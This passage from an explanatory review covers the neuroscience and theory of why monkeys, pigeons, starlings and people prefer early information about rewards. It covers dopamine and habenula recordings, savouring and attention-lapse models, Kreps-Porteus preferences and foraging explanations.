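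The recordings are good evidence that the monkeys' brains gave the sure option a higher value, but they don't show where the extra value came from. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka modelled their data by adding a bonus for informative cues. Niv and Chan point out that this doesn't explain how the brain would know how big the bonus should be.

### Neurons that fire in anticipation of information

A prediction error signal lasts a fraction of a second, but a monkey can stay interested in an answer for as long as it has to wait. White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, looked for neurons that could sustain this interest. They recorded from three connected areas: the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and parts of the striatum and the pallidum, deeper in the brain.

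Researchers first showed monkeys pictures that meant a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice. Many neurons in all three areas changed their firing most when the outcome was uncertain. These neurons responded weakly to both the 0% and 100% pictures, whereas a neuron that responded to a picture's value would have differed most between those two. In 32 of the 165 neurons, the response to 50% differed clearly from the response to 25% and 75%, and in 31 of those it was stronger.

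Such neurons might be anticipating either the uncertain juice or the news about it. To separate the two, White and colleagues used pictures that promised juice three seconds later with a probability of 0, 50 or 100%. One second after the picture, the monkey saw a coloured cue, which was informative for some pictures and meaningless for others. A neuron that anticipates juice should behave in the same way before either kind of cue. But 65 of 154 neurons responded differently to uncertainty when an informative cue was on its way. In many of them, activity built up until the informative cue appeared and then subsided. When the cue was going to be meaningless, it built up later, before the moment when the juice would or wouldn't arrive. (In the pallidum, the build-up was often a fall in firing.)

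The monkeys' gaze changed in a similar way. Just before an informative cue, they were more likely to be looking at the 50% picture than at the 100% picture, which signalled twice as much juice. They hardly licked then, so they were probably not expecting a drink yet. The neurons' activity began to change before the monkeys moved their eyes towards or away from the picture, and it changed first in the cingulate cortex.

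White and colleagues then tested whether this activity affects behaviour. In their task, monkeys had to look at a picture to reveal the cue, and they normally looked sooner at pictures that led to informative cues. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons, into one side of the brain at a time, because each side mainly controls movements towards the opposite side. They injected the striatum in nine sessions and the pallidum in eight. The monkeys' bias towards informative pictures shrank when the pictures were on the side opposite the injection, and did not clearly change when they were on the same side. The bias stayed the same in 26 control sessions with saline or a sham injection.

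Injections into the striatum made the monkeys slower to look at informative pictures, while injections into the pallidum made them quicker to look at uninformative ones. The injections into the striatum did not make the monkeys less willing to work in general, so sleepiness or a loss of thirst is unlikely to explain the slowing. This is some of the best causal evidence that particular neurons drive information seeking, although it measures how quickly a monkey looks, not how much juice it would give up for information.

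Bromberg-Martin and Monosov (2020), in *Neural circuitry of information seeking*, propose that these neurons and the dopamine system support each other. The neurons would prepare the brain for the arrival of information, when a prediction error is likely. Those errors could in turn train the neurons to anticipate information, because a large error in either direction means that the animal has just learned a lot. The 2019 experiments did not test this hypothesis.

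### Separate codes for information and water

If the brain combined information and water into a single value from the start, an animal would have trouble telling which it was about to get. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov give the example of a restaurant customer, who is happy to receive either the menu or the meal but would notice if one came instead of the other.

In their 2015 experiment, in which monkeys gave up water for early news, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin also recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps animals evaluate their options. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues report that most of these neurons did not add information and water together, and that the codes for the two were orthogonal, meaning that a neuron's response to more water did not predict its response to information.

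In mice, too, the value of information and the amount of water produce distinct patterns of neural activity. In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* on July 30, 2026, Jennifer Bussell and colleagues trained mice to associate some odours with information and others with different amounts of water, and monitored many neurons at once. About 20% of orbitofrontal neurons behaved differently when the mouse expected information, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

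This may be how the orbitofrontal cortex treats options in general. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) gave monkeys options with several attributes, each shown by its own cue. The neurons responded to the value of whichever attribute the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes.

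The agreement between the mouse and monkey studies is encouraging, but Bromberg-Martin co-wrote both. He also co-wrote every other monkey study of information described here, so these studies are not fully independent of one another.

To choose between an offer with more juice and one with more information, a monkey's brain has to weigh the two against each other at some point. In the 2024 study that tested people and monkeys on the same task, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues looked for where this happens. In monkeys R and Z, they recorded 375 neurons in the habenula and 294 in the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula.

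The researchers first used each monkey's choices to estimate how much it valued every offer, based on the offer's juice, information, uncertainty and timing. They then modelled each neuron's firing in two ways, one using only the offer's total value and the other giving each attribute its own weight. They divided how well the first model explained the firing by how well the second did. A ratio of 1 means total value explains the firing as well as the separate weights do, so the neuron may be signalling total value. A ratio of 0 means total value explains none of the firing.

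Habenula neurons mostly scored high, many of them close to 1, while pallidum neurons were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. One pallidum neuron responded to information but not to the amount of juice, and it responded more strongly when the outcome was uncertain and the news came early. Another responded to juice but not to information, so it would have appeared to signal total value if the researchers had varied only the juice.

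The neurons responded more strongly to information for the 50/50 offers than for the 25/50/25 offers, so their responses, like the monkeys' choices, followed the standard deviation rather than entropy.

### What happens when researchers stimulate the habenula

The monkeys in this task saw the two offers one after the other. When a habenula neuron fired more than usual for an offer, as it would for a worse one, the monkey was less likely to choose that offer. The link was stronger for the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two.

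To test whether this firing affects choice, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues stimulated the habenula with a weak electric current for half a second while one of the offers was on the screen. Because the habenula fires more for worse offers, extra firing should make an offer less attractive. Stimulation during the second offer made both monkeys less likely to choose it. The effect was equivalent to removing 0.164 ml of juice from the offer for monkey R and 0.036 ml for monkey Z. Stimulation during the first offer had no clear effect, perhaps because the monkeys had time to look at it again before choosing.

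For monkey R, this was more than three times the 0.048 ml of juice it gave up on average for information. The two monkeys differed greatly, and two are too few to show which is more typical. The current may also have activated nerve fibres that pass through the habenula, although the researchers chose settings meant to limit this. They checked that the current did not simply trigger eye movements.

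The stimulation shows that activity in or near the habenula can change a decision as the monkey makes it, not only through slow learning. It does not show that the habenula makes monkeys want information. The effect was consistent with a fixed reduction in the offer's value, as expected if the current made any offer less attractive, with or without information. Stronger evidence would be a change in how much juice a monkey gives up for information while the value it places on juice stays the same. The muscimol injections came closer to isolating an effect on information, but only in the timing of eye movements.

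### Brain imaging and drugs in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human evidence comes from brain scans that measure blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. Each measurement averages over many neurons. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describe a study that found responses to information prediction errors in the part of the midbrain that contains the dopamine neurons. The responses were larger when the news was likely to be about winning money than when it was likely to be about losing it. Signal strength in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the dopamine, predicted how much people preferred to know.

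In another imaging study, people could pay for a partial hint about a lottery before deciding whether to enter it. The hint was useful for that decision, but people also valued it beyond its use. The hint's total value correlated with activity in many of the same areas as the value of money, including the ventral striatum. Recordings from electrodes on the scalp also suggest an overlap, since prediction errors about money and about information produce electrical responses with very similar timing and position. These methods cannot show whether the same neurons respond to both money and information. On a scan, two groups of neurons in the same small area would look like a single group.

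In 2020 Vellani and colleagues gave some participants L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and others a placebo. The placebo group looked for more information about possible gains than about possible losses. L-DOPA blunted this preference, according to the review *Active information sampling in health and disease*. The drug therefore changed how much the content of the news mattered. If dopamine simply set the strength of people's curiosity, one would expect the drug to change their interest in gains and losses alike.

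L-DOPA acts throughout the brain for hours, so this result can't be traced to the brief bursts that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded. Most other studies of drugs that raise or lower dopamine's effects found no significant change in how much information people gathered, whether they were healthy or ill. The review suggests that the results may differ because the studies used different kinds of information, and that dopamine may matter more when people can't use the information but may enjoy hearing it.

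## The view that good-news cues or the pleasure of waiting carry the value

Several theories explain the extra value that monkeys and people give to early news without assuming that anyone wants information for its own sake. Each has to explain why good and bad surprises don't cancel out.

### How a cue becomes a reward

Conditioned reinforcement is the oldest of these explanations. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the standard demonstration. Rats see a visual cue followed by food until the cue alone makes them salivate. They then get a lever that turns on the cue but brings no food, and they press it repeatedly.

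Some animals seem to want the cue itself. In *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) describe experiments in which a metal lever appears a few seconds before food drops into a dish, whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the dish and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it. Both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but well-trained sign-trackers get a large burst of dopamine when the lever appears. They keep approaching it even after the food has stopped coming.

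On this view, Wyckoff's pigeons stood on the pedal because they wanted to see the red light that came with food. But the pedal also produced a light that came with no food. As Ajuwon and colleagues point out, if a cue becomes attractive by coming before food, a cue that comes before no food should become unattractive. According to the review *To know or not to know?*, the usual answer is that bad-news cues put animals off only weakly or that animals ignore them. The review describes this account as appealing because it doesn't require animals to have evolved a sensitivity to something as abstract as uncertainty. But the account still needs a reason why bad news should count for less.

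*Observing and conditioned reinforcement* (Dinsmoor, 1983) proposes that animals choose what they look at, and look at good news for longer. In an invented example, rich and poor periods last 60 seconds each, and food comes twice in every rich period. The pigeon stays on the pedal throughout the rich period, but in the poor period it steps off after 15 seconds of green. It has then eaten twice during 75 seconds of coloured lights, a rate of 1.6 meals a minute, and not at all during 45 seconds of the plain white key. Ordinary conditioning would make the coloured lights more attractive than the white one, even though the pedal has no effect on the food.

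This explanation works well when the bird can leave the pedal, but less well when the animal can't get away from the bad news. Beierholm and Dayan note that critics cited experiments of the second kind against Dinsmoor. In the 2009 monkey experiment, the cue stayed on the screen whatever the monkey did, although the monkey could look away.

A more direct test is to offer people only bad news. Suppose one option shows a cue on some unrewarded trials and never on rewarded ones. Seeing the cue means that no reward is coming, and not seeing it makes a reward more likely. Someone who wants information should choose this option over one whose cue means nothing, while someone who wants to see good-news cues should not.

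In the first three of five short experiments by Fantino and Silberberg (2010), participants preferred either occasional good news or a meaningless cue to occasional bad news. In the fourth, they preferred bad news to the meaningless cue, but seeing no change after choosing the bad-news option reliably meant good news. The fifth experiment weakened that link, and the results fell in between. Fantino and Silberberg conclude that information is rewarding only when it is positive or useful.

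The fourth experiment could also mean that people want information of either kind but only notice that no news is good news when the connection is very obvious. Beierholm and Dayan describe the human evidence on this point as confusing, partly because people may believe they can control the outcome.

### A curve that favors good news

A curve can express the same idea. Let x be the reward that a cue leads the animal to expect, and suppose the animal values the cue at w(x) instead of x. If the curve is convex, meaning it gets steeper as x rises, the good-news cue gains more than the bad-news cue loses. A simple example is w(x) = x².

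The two options from the start of the report both give a reward of 1 half the time. The informative option leads to a cue worth 1² = 1 or a cue worth 0² = 0, for an average of 0.5. The uninformative option always leads to a cue followed by an average reward of 0.5, which makes the cue worth 0.5² = 0.25. The informative option is therefore worth twice as much, although both options give the same average reward.

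The curve also implies a taste for risk, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out the similarity between the two. A cue that promises a sure reward of 0.7 is worth 0.7² = 0.49, so the animal would turn down a sure 0.7 for a gamble that pays 0.5 on average, as long as a cue announces the result early. But most people in the 2024 coin task avoided risk and still gave up money for information. A defender could use one curve for cues and another for rewards, but the curve for cues would then have little support beyond the behaviour it was meant to explain.

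In an experiment that Spetch and colleagues published in 1990, some pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time, with an informative cue, to one that gave food every time. This is another difficulty, because no curve of this kind can produce that choice. The certain option leads to a cue worth w(1) on every trial, and the uncertain option leads to an equally good cue on only half of the trials.

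This view can explain the pigeons' choices only if the same promise of food is worth more when the bird was unsure of getting it. *When Good News Leads to Bad Choices*, a review of this research, attributes the preference to signals for good news "in a context of uncertainty". Work on sign-tracking suggests that uncertainty does change how animals treat cues, but in a way that fits the theory poorly. Heck and colleagues report that rats respond more strongly to an uninformative cue, which is only sometimes followed by food, than to one that always is. Biting a lever is different from choosing an option that makes the lever appear, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it does suggest that a cue's attraction doesn't depend simply on the food it promises.

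### When attention lapses during the wait

Beierholm and Dayan attribute the asymmetry to the uninformative cue. An animal waiting for a drink has to keep in mind what it is waiting for, and they assume that it loses track more often when its prospects are poor. They call this a Pavlovian response, a built-in reaction to the expectation of something good or bad that occurs even when it does the animal no good. Once the animal loses track, it treats the rest of the wait as worthless until the reward brings its attention back.

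Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of losing track during a wait is 0.2 × (1 − V), where V is the learned value of the cue. After the good-news cue, V is 1 and the animal never loses track. After the bad-news cue, V is 0 and it loses track 20% of the time, but this costs nothing because no reward was coming. The lapses do matter after the uninformative cue. Its value would be 0.5 if the animal always paid attention, but each lapse pulls the estimate down, and a lower estimate makes lapses more likely. The value settles where

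V = 0.5 × [1 − 0.2 × (1 − V)]

which gives V ≈ 0.444, with a lapse on about 11% of waits. The informative option is still worth 0.5, the average of its two cues. Bad news does make the animal disengage most, as one would expect, but the informative option wins because of the milder disengagement after no news.

A gap of 0.056 seems too small to explain monkeys that chose information on 80% of trials or more. But many models of choice assume that the chance of picking the better option depends on the gap and on how sensitive the chooser is to it:

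chance of choosing the informative option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

With a sensitivity β of 25, the animal chooses information 80% of the time, as monkey Z did. With a β of 80, it does so about 99% of the time, close to monkey V's rate. Beierholm and Dayan's simulations also reproduced the difference between the two monkeys by changing only β. In these simulations, the prediction error rose for the informative target and fell for the uninformative one, as the firing of the dopamine neurons did.

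Beierholm and Dayan also point out that the monkeys changed their choices slowly, over some 1,200 to 2,400 free choices, and suggest that the animals therefore can't have valued information very much. That fits a small bias, but it doesn't fit so easily with how much water monkeys later gave up for information. With the numbers above, the animal should give up at most 0.056 of an average reward of 0.5, or about 11%, whereas some of the monkeys in the 2015 experiment accepted up to 25% less water. More frequent lapses would raise the limit, but Beierholm and Dayan describe lapses as seemingly rare.

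The habenula recordings can't rule the theory out either. If a monkey undervalues the meaningless cue by 0.17 ml, the sure option is worth 0.46 ml, the never option 0.29 ml and the maybe option 0.375 ml. The prediction errors are then identical to those of a monkey that values information at 0.17 ml. But to lose 0.17 ml from an average drink of 0.46 ml, the monkey would have to lose track on more than a third of its waits.

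The model makes a prediction that could confirm it. After an uninformative cue, a monkey that has kept track expects a 50% chance of the big drink, while one that has lost track expects nothing. Its dopamine neurons should therefore respond about twice as strongly to the big drink on trials when it has lost track. A plot of the responses might then show two peaks, though these would be hard to see because dopamine neurons fire so slowly.

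The model also can't explain the results from the certain-reward pigeons, because it assumes that a sure reward holds the animal's attention best. Beierholm and Dayan acknowledge that they can't explain so strong an effect. They also say that any rival account must explain why the good and bad cues together are worth more than twice the uninformative one. They note that the pleasure of looking forward to a reward isn't enough to explain this, since that pleasure could simply be proportional to the reward expected.

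### The pleasure of looking forward

Economists have used the pleasure of waiting to explain choices about timing since at least the 1980s. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to include the feelings people have about an outcome before they know what it is.

Caplin and Leahy show that these feelings can make people change their plans. Someone might choose a safe investment to sleep well this year. By the end of the year the good sleep is in the past, so the same person may now prefer to take the risk. They also use an investing example to show that anticipation could affect asset prices.

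A theory that counts feelings can explain almost any choice if the theorist is free to pick the feelings. Caplin seems to have seen this problem. In *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), a lecture on this line of work, Caplin describes the work's starting point as "purely conceptual" and recalls later becoming "obsessed with testability".

Economists call the pleasure of waiting for something good savouring, and the displeasure of waiting for something bad dread. Savouring alone doesn't make people want early news, as the lottery ticket with a $10 prize shows. Suppose an evening spent looking forward to a sure $10 is worth $2. If savouring is proportional to the chance of winning, an evening spent with a 50% chance is worth $1. A ticket-holder who doesn't find out early gets an average of $5 from the prize and $1 from the evening, for a total of $6. One who does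 has a $2 evening half the time and an ordinary evening otherwise, which also averages $1, so the total is the same.

The value of savouring therefore can't always be proportional to the chance of winning. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, propose that people savour a reward more when they have just had unexpected news of it. If the surprise makes the winner's evening worth $3, early news brings the average total to 0.5 × $13 = $6.50, and is worth paying up to fifty cents for. This assumes that losers don't mind hearing early. If the bad news made a loser's evening worse by $1, the average gain from early news would be zero.

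### How surprise could boost savouring

Iigaya and colleagues built this idea into a temporal-difference learner. Suppose a cue promises a reward R after a wait of T seconds. At t seconds into the wait, the pleasure of anticipation is R × e^(−ν(T − t)), which grows as the reward gets closer. The value of the cue is all of this pleasure added up over the wait, plus the reward itself, with both discounted for delay:

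value of the cue = η × R × (e^(−γT) − e^(−νT)) / (ν − γ) + R × e^(−γT)

Here γ is the discount rate, ν sets how steeply anticipation rises towards the end, and η is the weight given to anticipation. A longer wait gives more time for savouring but also delays the reward, so the value usually rises and then falls as the wait gets longer. George Loewenstein, who proposed the economic theory of savouring in 1987, found this pattern when he asked people about imaginary rewards.

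The reward R multiplies both terms. A 50% chance of R is therefore worth half as much as a sure R, and early news is worth nothing, as in the example of the $2 evening. To change this, Iigaya and colleagues let the weight depend on the prediction error δ at the cue:

η = η₀ + c × |δ|

The bars denote absolute value, so the size of the error matters but its sign does not. Uninformative cues and cues for a certain reward cause no error, so only informative cues that follow a choice with an uncertain reward get the boost.

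The boost feeds on itself. Write S for the savouring term without its weight and D for the discounted reward, and suppose that the informative option pays half the time and that its bad-news cue is worth nothing. If the good-news cue is worth Q, the option is worth Q/2, so the prediction error at the good-news cue is also Q/2. Putting this into the formula gives

Q = (η₀ + c × Q/2) × S + D

and therefore

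Q = (η₀S + D) / (1 − cS/2)

A higher value makes the news more surprising, which raises the value further. The value settles as long as cS/2 is less than 1. Beyond that point it would grow without limit, so Iigaya and colleagues also tried a version in which the boost levels off, and they got similar results.

A sure reward is worth η₀S + D, and an unsignalled 50% chance of it is worth half of that. The informative option is worth Q/2, which is more than the unsignalled chance whenever there is any boost, and more than the sure reward when cS is greater than 1. The table shows the results for a reward of 1 with the settings that Iigaya and colleagues used for the pigeon experiments. They fixed only the ratios between the settings, so the delays here are based on an assumed discount rate of 0.1 per second.

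| Wait after the cue | Sure reward | 50% chance, informative cue | 50% chance, uninformative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 14 seconds | 1.75 | 3.49 | 0.87 |
| 40 seconds | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

When the wait is very short, there is little time for savouring, and the modelled pigeon prefers the sure food. It switches to the informative gamble for waits of about 5 to 31 seconds, then switches back because it discounts distant pleasures heavily. The birds in the 1990 experiment did choose the uncertain food more often as the wait grew, and some pecked eagerly while waiting after good news but not while waiting for certain food. The switch back is a new prediction, and only one of the four birds showed any sign of it. The birds also differed a lot.

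The same equations correctly rank the three options from the 2011 monkey experiment, and without the boost they predict no preference. They also reproduce the error signals seen in the habenula. Iigaya and colleagues therefore argue that habenula neurons may signal ordinary reward prediction errors, for a reward that includes the pleasure of waiting. This gives a reason for a monkey to overvalue the big-drink cue, whereas the explanation based on a bonus for information only assumes there is one.

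In the monkey model, though, the small drink is still a reward, and a bad surprise boosts savouring just as a good one does. A monkey that has just learned it will get 0.04 ml instead of 0.88 ml should therefore look forward to its 0.04 ml more than if it had known all along. This prediction is psychologically implausible, although the effect on the monkey's choices is tiny because the drink is so small.

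### Longer waits in people

If people want early news so that they can savour good outcomes, they should want it more when they have longer to wait. Iigaya and colleagues tested this with heterosexual men, using as rewards pictures of female models that earlier participants had rated as attractive. Money would have been less suitable because people can't spend it as soon as they receive it in an experiment, so it is unclear what they are waiting for.

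In the first experiment, 14 men chose between two coloured targets, each of which led to a picture half the time. One target immediately produced a shape that showed whether a picture was coming, and the other left the screen blank. The wait increased across blocks of trials, from 2.5 seconds to 7.5, 20 and then 40. On average the men had no preference at the two shorter waits, but they clearly preferred to know at 20 and 40 seconds.

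Two other explanations remain. The men may have wanted something to look at instead of a blank screen for 40 seconds, or their preference may have changed simply because the session was dragging on. A second experiment with 31 new participants addressed both. The uninformative option now showed a picture of a turtle during the wait, while the informative one showed a butterfly or an ant. The wait varied randomly between 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds, with a row of hourglasses showing its length, and the targets were labelled "Find out now" and "Keep it secret". The men again had no clear preference for waits of up to 10 seconds and preferred to find out at 20 and 40.

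The boost alone doesn't explain the lack of preference at short waits, since it should favor information at any delay. When Iigaya and colleagues fitted their model to the first experiment, they were surprised to find that the men treated getting no picture as a loss, about as bad as a picture was good. Bad news then boosts dread just as good news boosts savouring. In the fitted model, dread comes mostly in the last few seconds before the outcome, while savouring builds up over a longer time. With the average fitted values, total savouring is about one and a half times total dread for a 2.5-second wait and about five times for a 20-second wait. The two nearly cancel when the wait is short, which would explain the lack of preference.

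The full model fitted the choices better than versions without the boost, without dread or without discounting, and better than learning models based only on the pictures. But Iigaya and colleagues did not include a model in which people dislike each second of uncertainty, which would also predict a stronger preference for advance information when waits are longer. Beierholm and Dayan's model would predict this too, because it assumes a chance of disengaging in every second of the wait. In a control experiment, 11 other men went straight from waits of 2.5 seconds to waits of 40, and their choices changed more. They reported that the long waits were particularly unpleasant, which suggests they probably weren't savouring them.

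These experiments also didn't charge for information. In 2024, Embrey and colleagues added a price to the task and used points worth money as rewards instead of pictures. After every choice, 99 participants waited 20 seconds to see whether they had won. For 47 of them, one option was "Find Out Now", which showed a happy or sad face during the wait and paid 40 points on average. The other was "Keep It Secret", which showed a confused face and paid 60. The remaining 52 chose between a square and a triangle, which had the same two payoffs but gave no early news. All participants had to learn the payoffs over 60 trials.

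The odds of choosing the worse-paying option were 1.76 times as high when it brought early news. This supports the idea that people will pay for news that arrives well ahead of the outcome, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.03 to 2.98. The 20 points were worth only two cents, and people chose the worse option less often as they gained experience.

### A taste for early news without a reason

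Kreps and Porteus took a more abstract approach. They did not ask what people feel or notice while they wait. Their theory works out the value of a plan backwards from the end, one period at a time:

value today = W(what the person consumes today, expected value tomorrow)

The theorist chooses the curve W to fit the person. If W is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. The person prefers early news if W is convex and prefers to wait if W is concave.

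For example, suppose a lottery prize will be worth 1 or 0 tomorrow, with equal odds, and nothing is consumed today. Let W be the square of tomorrow's expected value. If the result comes out tomorrow, the expected value tonight is 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.5² = 0.25. If it comes out tonight, the expected value becomes either 1 or 0, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5. This person would accept a prize as low as 0.71 instead of 1 in exchange for knowing tonight, since 0.5 × 0.71² is also about 0.25.

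The arithmetic is the same as for a convex weighting of cues, but Kreps and Porteus have a separate curve for attitudes to the money itself, so a person can dislike risk and still like early news. Suppose tomorrow's value is the square root of the prize in dollars, and W raises the expected value to the power 1.5. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth as much as a sure $25 if the result comes out tomorrow, and as much as a sure $39.69 if it comes out tonight. Both are below the average prize of $50, so this person avoids risk either way, but would much rather know tonight. Most people in the 2024 coin task likewise disliked risk and preferred early news.

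The theory can describe someone who wants early news, someone who avoids it and someone who doesn't care. It can even reproduce a preference that grows with the wait, because each extra period between the news and the prize applies the curve once more. But it doesn't explain the curve's shape. Boosted savouring, lapses of attention and a plain dislike of uncertainty could each make the curve convex, so an experiment that finds a preference for early news supports the theory's description without showing which of them is the cause.

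Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka cite four studies from 1994 to 2008, including one by the economists Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter, as showing that people often prefer to have their uncertainty resolved early. In a later experiment, *Paying for confidence* (2010), Eliaz and Schotter found that people would pay to learn how likely a decision was to turn out well, even though the answer would not change what they decided. Their explanation was that people want to feel confident about a choice as they make it. A convex W cannot represent that motive, because the curve depends only on when people learn the outcome, not on whether they chose it.

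## The view that a foraging rule misfires in the laboratory

Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection shapes behaviour, look for the explanation in the conditions animals evolved in. A fox that sees a rabbit disappear down a hole can stop chasing it and look for other food, so the early bad news saves it time. An animal in an experiment gets the same kind of news but has to wait anyway, so the news is useless to it. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, argue that the animal still wants the news because it follows a rule that evolved where animals could leave and such information was nearly always useful.

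### Starlings that gave up most of their food

The argument responds to a series of pigeon experiments by Thomas Zentall and colleagues. Wyckoff's pigeons lost no food by standing on the pedal, but Zentall's had to give up food to get information. They chose between an option that gave food 20% of the time and showed immediately whether it was coming, and an option that gave food 50% of the time with no such signal. They preferred the first. A bird that always chooses it gives up 60% of the food it could have had.

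Vasconcelos and colleagues repeated this with six wild-caught starlings. On each choice trial, the bird pecked one of two white keys. If it pecked the informative key, the key turned one of two colours for 10 seconds. One colour, which appeared 20% of the time, meant two food pellets were coming, and the other meant no food. The uninformative key also turned one of two colours, but food followed each colour half the time. Trials were separated by 25 seconds.

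By the end of ten daily sessions, the starlings chose the informative key 99.9% of the time. The researchers then lowered that key's chance of giving food. At 15% and 10% the birds hardly changed their behaviour, although at 10% they were giving up 80% of the food they could have had. At 5% they still chose it about 75% of the time on average, but the six birds varied so much that this average could have been due to chance, though later papers sometimes cite it as a clear preference. At 0% they switched to the other key.

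The birds knew what each colour meant but still chose the key that usually led to the bad-news colour. When they could choose between the colours directly, they picked the good-news colour over the uninformative ones more than 80% of the time, and picked the bad-news colour only about 5% of the time.

### How much time leaving would save

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this with a model from foraging theory, which assumes that animals try to get as much food as possible per unit of time. Suppose a predator searches for s seconds on average before it finds prey, then chases it for t seconds and catches it with probability p. If it has to finish every chase, it gets

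meals per second = p / (s + t)

If it learns at the start of the chase that the prey will escape, it can give up at once. Only the successful chases then take any time, so it gets

meals per second = p / (s + p × t)

The full model also includes the time spent eating, but this adds the same amount to every meal and doesn't change which prey is better.

The table applies these formulas to the odds from the starling experiment, with chases of 10 seconds. Each number is in meals per minute.

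| Type of prey | 2-second search | 25-second search | Search time ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, caught 50% of the time | 2.5 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Informative, caught 20% of the time, predator has to finish the chase | 1.0 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Informative, caught 20% of the time, predator can give up | 3.0 | 0.44 | 6 |

A predator that can give up does better with the informative prey when the search takes two seconds, even though it catches that prey much less often, but it does worse when the search takes 25 seconds. For these odds, the informative prey is better only if the search takes less than a third as long as the chase. If the predator catches the informative prey 5% of the time, the search has to take less than an eighteenth as long as the chase.

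The chance to leave can't explain the starlings' choices by itself, because the gap between their trials was two and a half times as long as the wait for food. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore also assume that the birds ignore search time when they compare two options. They take the reason from learning theory. If an animal judges each cue against the average for its whole environment, search time affects every cue equally and cancels out when the animal compares two of them.

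Without the search time, the second formula becomes p / (p × t), which is 1/t. The probability cancels because only the time spent on successful chases counts. A bird following this rule would like the informative key as much at 10% as at 20%, which is what the starlings did. The model predicts the strength of the preference less well. If the birds divided their choices in proportion to the rates of 6 and 3 meals a minute, as in one common theory of choice, they would pick the informative key 67% of the time, not 99.9%.

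Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that ignoring search time can work in the wild, even though searches can be long, because foragers usually meet one prey at a time and only have to decide whether to pursue it. Prey that shows at once whether it will escape is always worth a try, since the forager loses almost nothing if it fails. In support, they found that when only one key was available, the starlings were quicker to peck it if it was the informative one, and that these reaction times accurately predicted which key the birds chose when they had both.

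### When the news arrives too late

If early news is attractive because it could save time, news that arrives just before the outcome should have no appeal. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with three new groups of starlings. The control group did much the same task as before and chose the informative key 98% of the time. In the late-news group, a peck on the informative key started a 10-second wait, and the colour appeared only at the end. The bird then pecked the coloured key and got its food or nothing. These starlings almost never chose the informative key, although its colours were as reliable as before.

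The late-news result shows that the birds wanted the news early, but other theories also predict it. A bird that enjoys looking forward to food can't do so if the good news comes with the meal. A bird that loses track during uncertain waits would lose track equally often with either key.

For the third group, the researchers removed the colour that signalled food, so the key went dark for 10 seconds when food was coming. If the birds had chosen the informative key because they liked seeing a bright, rare signal of food, they should have lost interest in it. They preferred the richer key at first, but after a few sessions they switched and ended up choosing the informative one 98% of the time. Because a dark key can also become a sign of food, this result counts only against theories that require a striking signal.

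### Time that birds do not count

A more distinctive prediction is that animals should ignore how long they wait after bad news. Fortes, Vasconcelos and Machado (2016), in *Testing the Boundaries of "Paradoxical" Predictions*, tested this in pigeons with the usual 20% and 50% options. Each time a pigeon preferred the informative option, they lengthened its bad-news cue, eventually to at least 200 seconds. The pigeons still preferred the informative option when the other gave 35 times more food. In another experiment they made bad news more frequent, and the preference persisted despite a ninefold difference in food.

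The foraging argument explains why bad news would count for less than good news, which the conditioned reinforcement account did not. Animals that left after bad news did not lose the time that followed, so natural selection did not favor counting that time. Both accounts can be right, since conditioned reinforcement describes what happens in the bird's head and the foraging argument describes how that process evolved.

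The argument also answers the objection that the birds had thousands of trials in which to learn that they couldn't leave. If their learning leaves out the time after bad news, more trials only improve their estimate of the wrong quantity. The starlings without a good-news colour fit this explanation, since they started by choosing the better option and learned to choose the worse one.

But showing that a flaw would have done no harm in the wild doesn't explain why birds have it. A temporal-difference learner counts all the time that passes, including the time after a cue that rules out reward, unless something stops it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite older research suggesting that animals disengage from a task after such a cue. A bird that stops paying attention might not register how long it then waits, though nobody has shown that this happens in the starlings.

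The argument assumes that animals would leave if they could. In *Do pigeons (columba livia) use information about the absence of food appropriately?*, Fortes, Machado and Vasconcelos (2017) let pigeons cut short a cue that signaled no food. The pigeons did so more often when the cues lasted longer, but with 20-second cues they still escaped only about half the time, less than one would expect if their ancestors had nearly always left.

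### News about how long the wait will be

Early news can also save time when food is certain but some meals take much longer to get than others. Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, offered seven pigeons two options that always led to food after either a short or a long wait. With the informative option, a colour showed which wait was coming. The average wait was always 12.5 seconds, but the difference between the short and long waits varied.

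In the wild, this difference would affect how useful the news is. Suppose a forager takes two seconds to find each meal. If it accepts every wait, it gets 4.1 meals a minute. If it can skip the long waits, it gets 4.3 when the waits are 10 and 15 seconds, and 6.7 when they are 5 and 20.

The pigeons couldn't skip anything, but their preferences followed the same order. They were indifferent when all the waits were equal. They chose the informative option 74% of the time for waits of 10 and 15 seconds, 78% for 7.5 and 17.5, and 88% for 5 and 20. Macías and colleagues conclude that the birds did not value information for its own sake, because birds that did should have preferred the informative option equally strongly whenever the waits differed.

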